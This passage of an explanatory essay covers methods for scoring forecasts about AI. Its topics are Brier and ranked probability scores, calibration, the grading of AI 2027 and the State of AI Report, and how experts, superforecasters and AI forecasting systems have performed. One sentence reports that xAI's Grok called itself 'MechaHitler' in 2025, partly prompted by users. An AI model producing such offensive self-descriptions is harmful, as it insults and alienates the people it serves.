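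Most questions about agent architecture have no market, so the base rate is the right reference for them. Someone could forecast the base rate without studying agent systems, so skill measured against it shows what the study added. A constant forecast of 50% is too easy to beat. If only 10% of such events happen, a person who always forecasts 10% gets an average Brier score of 0.09 and appears to have a skill of 64% when compared with that constant forecast.

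Suppose the components and interfaces versions of the specimen forecast come true and the organisation version doesn't. The probabilities of 80%, 62% and 15% would then have a mean Brier score of 0.07. Assigning all three the 57% base rate from earlier fields would have scored 0.23, so the forecaster's skill relative to that base rate would be 70%. Some of that skill would come from an easy prediction, because in 2026 the components version already needed only one more system to come true.

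The forecaster should name the reference forecast in advance, because the skill score depends on it. Different ways of counting the earlier fields gave estimates from 25% to 79%. If the organisation version fails, a forecast of 15% has a skill of 64% against a reference of 25%, and 96% against a reference of 79%.

Assessors also shouldn't use the ratio for a single question, because it is not a proper score in that case. If the reference forecast is 57%, someone who believes the probability is 15% would maximize their expected skill by reporting 24%. The difference between the two scores, here 0.32 − 0.02 = 0.30, is a better measure.

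### Forecasts of a date

Many forecasts are about when something will happen rather than whether it will. An assessor can split such a forecast into yes-or-no questions, one for each deadline, and add up their Brier scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that most leading systems will organise subagents the same way by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027, 70% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2029. If it happens in 2028, the four scores are 0.04, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, for a total of 0.42.

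| Deadline | Probability | Happened by then | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| End of 2027 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| End of 2028 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| End of 2029 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Total | | | 0.42 |

This method, the ranked probability score, gives credit for being close. The total would have been 0.82 if the event had come in 2029, and 1.42 if it hadn't come by the end of that year. Since one event determines all four answers, the assessor should count them as one forecast in a track record, not four.

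If the event hasn't happened yet, the assessor scores only the deadlines that have passed. At the start of 2028, the forecaster above would have a score of 0.29 from the first two rows, and the other two would remain unscored. Filling them in with a current guess would mix the assessor's opinion into the score.

Partial totals favour forecasters who expect the event to happen late. Suppose a rival had given 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% for the same deadlines. At the start of 2028, the rival would be far ahead, with a total of 0.01 against the first forecaster's 0.29. If the event then occurred in 2028, the rival's total would rise to 1.14 and the first forecaster's to only 0.42.

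A different bias arises when people review forecasts before the deadline. An event can happen early, but nobody can know that it has missed its deadline until the deadline passes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. AI did so in September 2026, so that forecast already has a Brier score of 0.86. If AI hadn't, the question would still be open and the forecast couldn't yet be counted as a success. Early reviews therefore overstate the share of forecasts that were too slow. Waiting until every question in the set is due avoids this bias.

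Some dates also depend on a condition. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's probabilities were 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. An assessor can use these as three deadlines, but all three forecasters assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible. If a government slowed it down, the forecasts would be void rather than wrong, and somebody would have to decide how much of a slowdown was enough to void them.

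### Calibration and the number of forecasts

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such forecasts come true. About 70% of a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts should come true. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 by splitting the mean Brier score into three parts. The assessor first groups the forecasts by their stated probability. If f is a group's probability, g is the share of that group that came true, and o is the share of all forecasts that came true, then:

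mean Brier score = mean of (f − g)² − mean of (g − o)² + o(1 − o)

The means are over all forecasts, so larger groups count more. The first part, reliability, measures poor calibration. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separated the events that happened from those that didn't, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the events.

A forecaster might give ten events an 80% chance, of which seven happen, and ten other events a 30% chance, of which two happen. Overall, 45% of the events happen. Reliability is 0.010, resolution is 0.0625 and uncertainty is 0.2475, so the mean score is 0.010 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.195. A forecaster who gave every event 45% would have perfect calibration but no resolution, and a worse score of 0.2475.

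These numbers are unreliable in small samples. If someone makes twenty forecasts at 70% and is perfectly calibrated, the share that comes true has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. There is about a 78% chance that between 12 and 16 of the twenty come true. For an overconfident forecaster whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time, the chance is still 58%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts, or 80.

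We can learn even less about a forecaster from a single forecast. An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five, so one failure doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong.

A forecaster could build a track record on agent systems sooner by forecasting many smaller questions, such as one for each feature on the coding sheet each year. These questions would provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions, because the same twenty systems and few leading products would determine most of the answers.

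### Predictions without probabilities or criteria

Most published predictions about AI give no probability and no resolution criteria. A grader can still score them, but has to make choices that the forecaster should have made, and those choices can change the result.

The first step is to split the prediction into separate claims. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades the previous ones. One prediction was that opposition to data centres would become a political issue and affect the 2026 US elections. According to the report's *Predictions*, opposition did become a campaign issue, but the report graded the forecast "partial" because it also called for an effect on the results. Readers would have learned more from a separate grade for each claim.

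Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partial and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% with half credit and 67% if they count as hits. None of these rates measures skill, because 48% would be impressive for predictions that usually fail and poor for nearly certain ones. Graders also can't recover a probability from the word "will". If partials count as misses, reading "will" as 90% would give a mean Brier score of 0.43, and reading it as 60% would give 0.26.

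Next, graders should write down how they will interpret each claim before they look at the outcome. The grading of *AI 2027* shows why this matters. The AI Futures Project published that scenario, a month-by-month account of AI progress, in April 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) divides the actual rate of progress by the predicted rate for each numerical claim, so 100% means that progress was exactly on schedule.

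| Choice by the grader | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Averages over categories of predictions | 58% to 66% |
| Mean of the 15 individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of the 15 individual predictions | 84% |
| Length of coding tasks, against the curve in the published graph | 66% |
| Length of coding tasks, against the curve the model should have produced | 104% |

The AI Futures Project's headline figure is about 65%. It prefers the category averages because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. That is a sensible reason, but the weights would be more convincing if a grader had chosen them before seeing the results. The last two rows differ because the original graph contained an error. Graders should use the published curve because that is the one readers saw in 2025.

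An average pace can also hide large individual errors. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, exceeded the predicted $18 billion, reaching about $20 billion.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may have occurred because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. A series of grades shows a trend only if each grade covers the same claims or new claims that the grader chose in advance.

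Several people should then grade the prediction separately, preferably including some who didn't write it. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would "frequently" update their models instead of finishing them once. The AI Futures Project judged that this had broadly happened, but a reader who had expected updates every day or week commented that the claim deserved a B or B-minus.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was more generous overall. It concluded that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, a month late. The scenario was only about five months old at the end of August, so five months of predicted progress took about six months, a pace of about 83% of the one predicted.

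Finally, graders should report unclear cases separately instead of marking them right or wrong. *AI 2027* predicted that chatbots would no longer threaten or insult people unprompted as severely as some had in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked. The AI Futures Project listed this as a possible counterexample but did not decide whether it was one. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes a similar case. Its author had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, concluded in the summer that the prediction had failed, and then found on closer inspection that the result was more ambiguous.

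Claims that were already true at publication belong in a separate group. The AI Futures Project says its passage on how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when published, and calls it an easy prediction. A grader would give the specimen forecast no credit for predicting tool use, which nearly all the harnesses already had in 2026.

### The record of experts and crowds

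Forecasts about AI from several years ahead are rare. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about risks to humanity and related technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

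The largest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, and logarithmic scores of 3.8 and 2.5, respectively. Both groups did badly, but the experts did noticeably better.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So they didn't underestimate technology in general, and a correction based on AI benchmarks may not apply to forecasts of how widely a design is adopted.

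Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals didn't beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Assessors could use "nothing changes" as a second reference for the specimen forecast, since a forecaster who can't beat it hasn't shown any insight into change.

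Forecasts made one year ahead were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey that asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through the organisers' newsletter and social media, and half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they weren't typical of experts.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
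| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, desktop tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

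Some forecasts were too high and others too low, and the largest errors were on questions that didn't involve benchmarks. Respondents also gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating in four areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The mean Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge the group's accuracy. The fourth question, on persuasion, was void because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework, and a fallback rule has to cover changes of this kind.

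More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel, which tracks the views of AI scientists, industry leaders and others every month. In October 2026, Todd, who is on the panel, compared several of its forecasts with outcomes. Most panelists expected AI to complete three-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the actual score was 94% by September.

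Todd concludes that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred. But Todd reviewed the forecasts before the year ended, and so could count those that AI had already passed but not those it would fail to reach. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue was still open and might prove too high. The misses on mathematics, however, are too large to be explained by the timing of the review.

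The panelists underestimated what AI could do, but the specimen forecast is about whether developers will build AI systems the same way, so the panelists' error isn't enough reason to raise its probability. Faster progress could bring convergence forward, or it could lead developers to replace today's common design before 2028.

### The record of AI forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best appeared to beat the human crowd but were significantly worse than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

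The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* also extrapolated the trend in AI performance to parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. It projected parity in June on questions generated from data series and in August on questions from prediction markets. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data-series questions in May, and one ranked above them on the market questions in July, so both projections were slightly too late.

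"Parity" also needs resolution criteria. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it means that a statistical test finds no clear difference between a system and the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and three others had values from 0.14 to 0.16. A test with few questions will often miss a real difference, so parity in this sense is easier to reach with less data. The institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to use statistical adjustment to compare people and machines on different questions.

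That adjustment can change a score even when the forecasts stay the same. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100% and one who always guesses 50% scores 50%, as Good Judgment, which sells human forecasting, explains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had answered only once, in July 2024. The index fell because the growing pool of questions had become harder.

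Dominus also points out that participants could see each question's market price, and that copying it would have given them an index of 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it exactly. A good score on these questions can therefore come mostly from the price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

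Two contests run by Metaculus avoid the problem of old human answers. In the first, in spring 2026, a team of AI systems competed against a team of ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts the organisers hid from the AI systems. The AI team trailed by 1.25 points on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, a similar AI team had trailed by 20 points. In the 2026 contest, nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every AI system, although one contest can't establish that ranking for certain.

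The second was the Metaculus Cup, which ended on September 5. AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. On ordinary questions, the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters.

A forecast about agent architecture in 2028 looks much further ahead than those questions, since the spring contest's were settled within about five months and most of the settled ForecastBench questions are short too. It also depends on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that developers will agree on memory if they already agree on subagents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that the researchers working on a new test still thought them weaker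 than top superforecasters. An AI system's probability for the specimen forecast is worth recording next to the human ones, with the same date and criteria, but its record on short questions doesn't yet justify giving it more weight.
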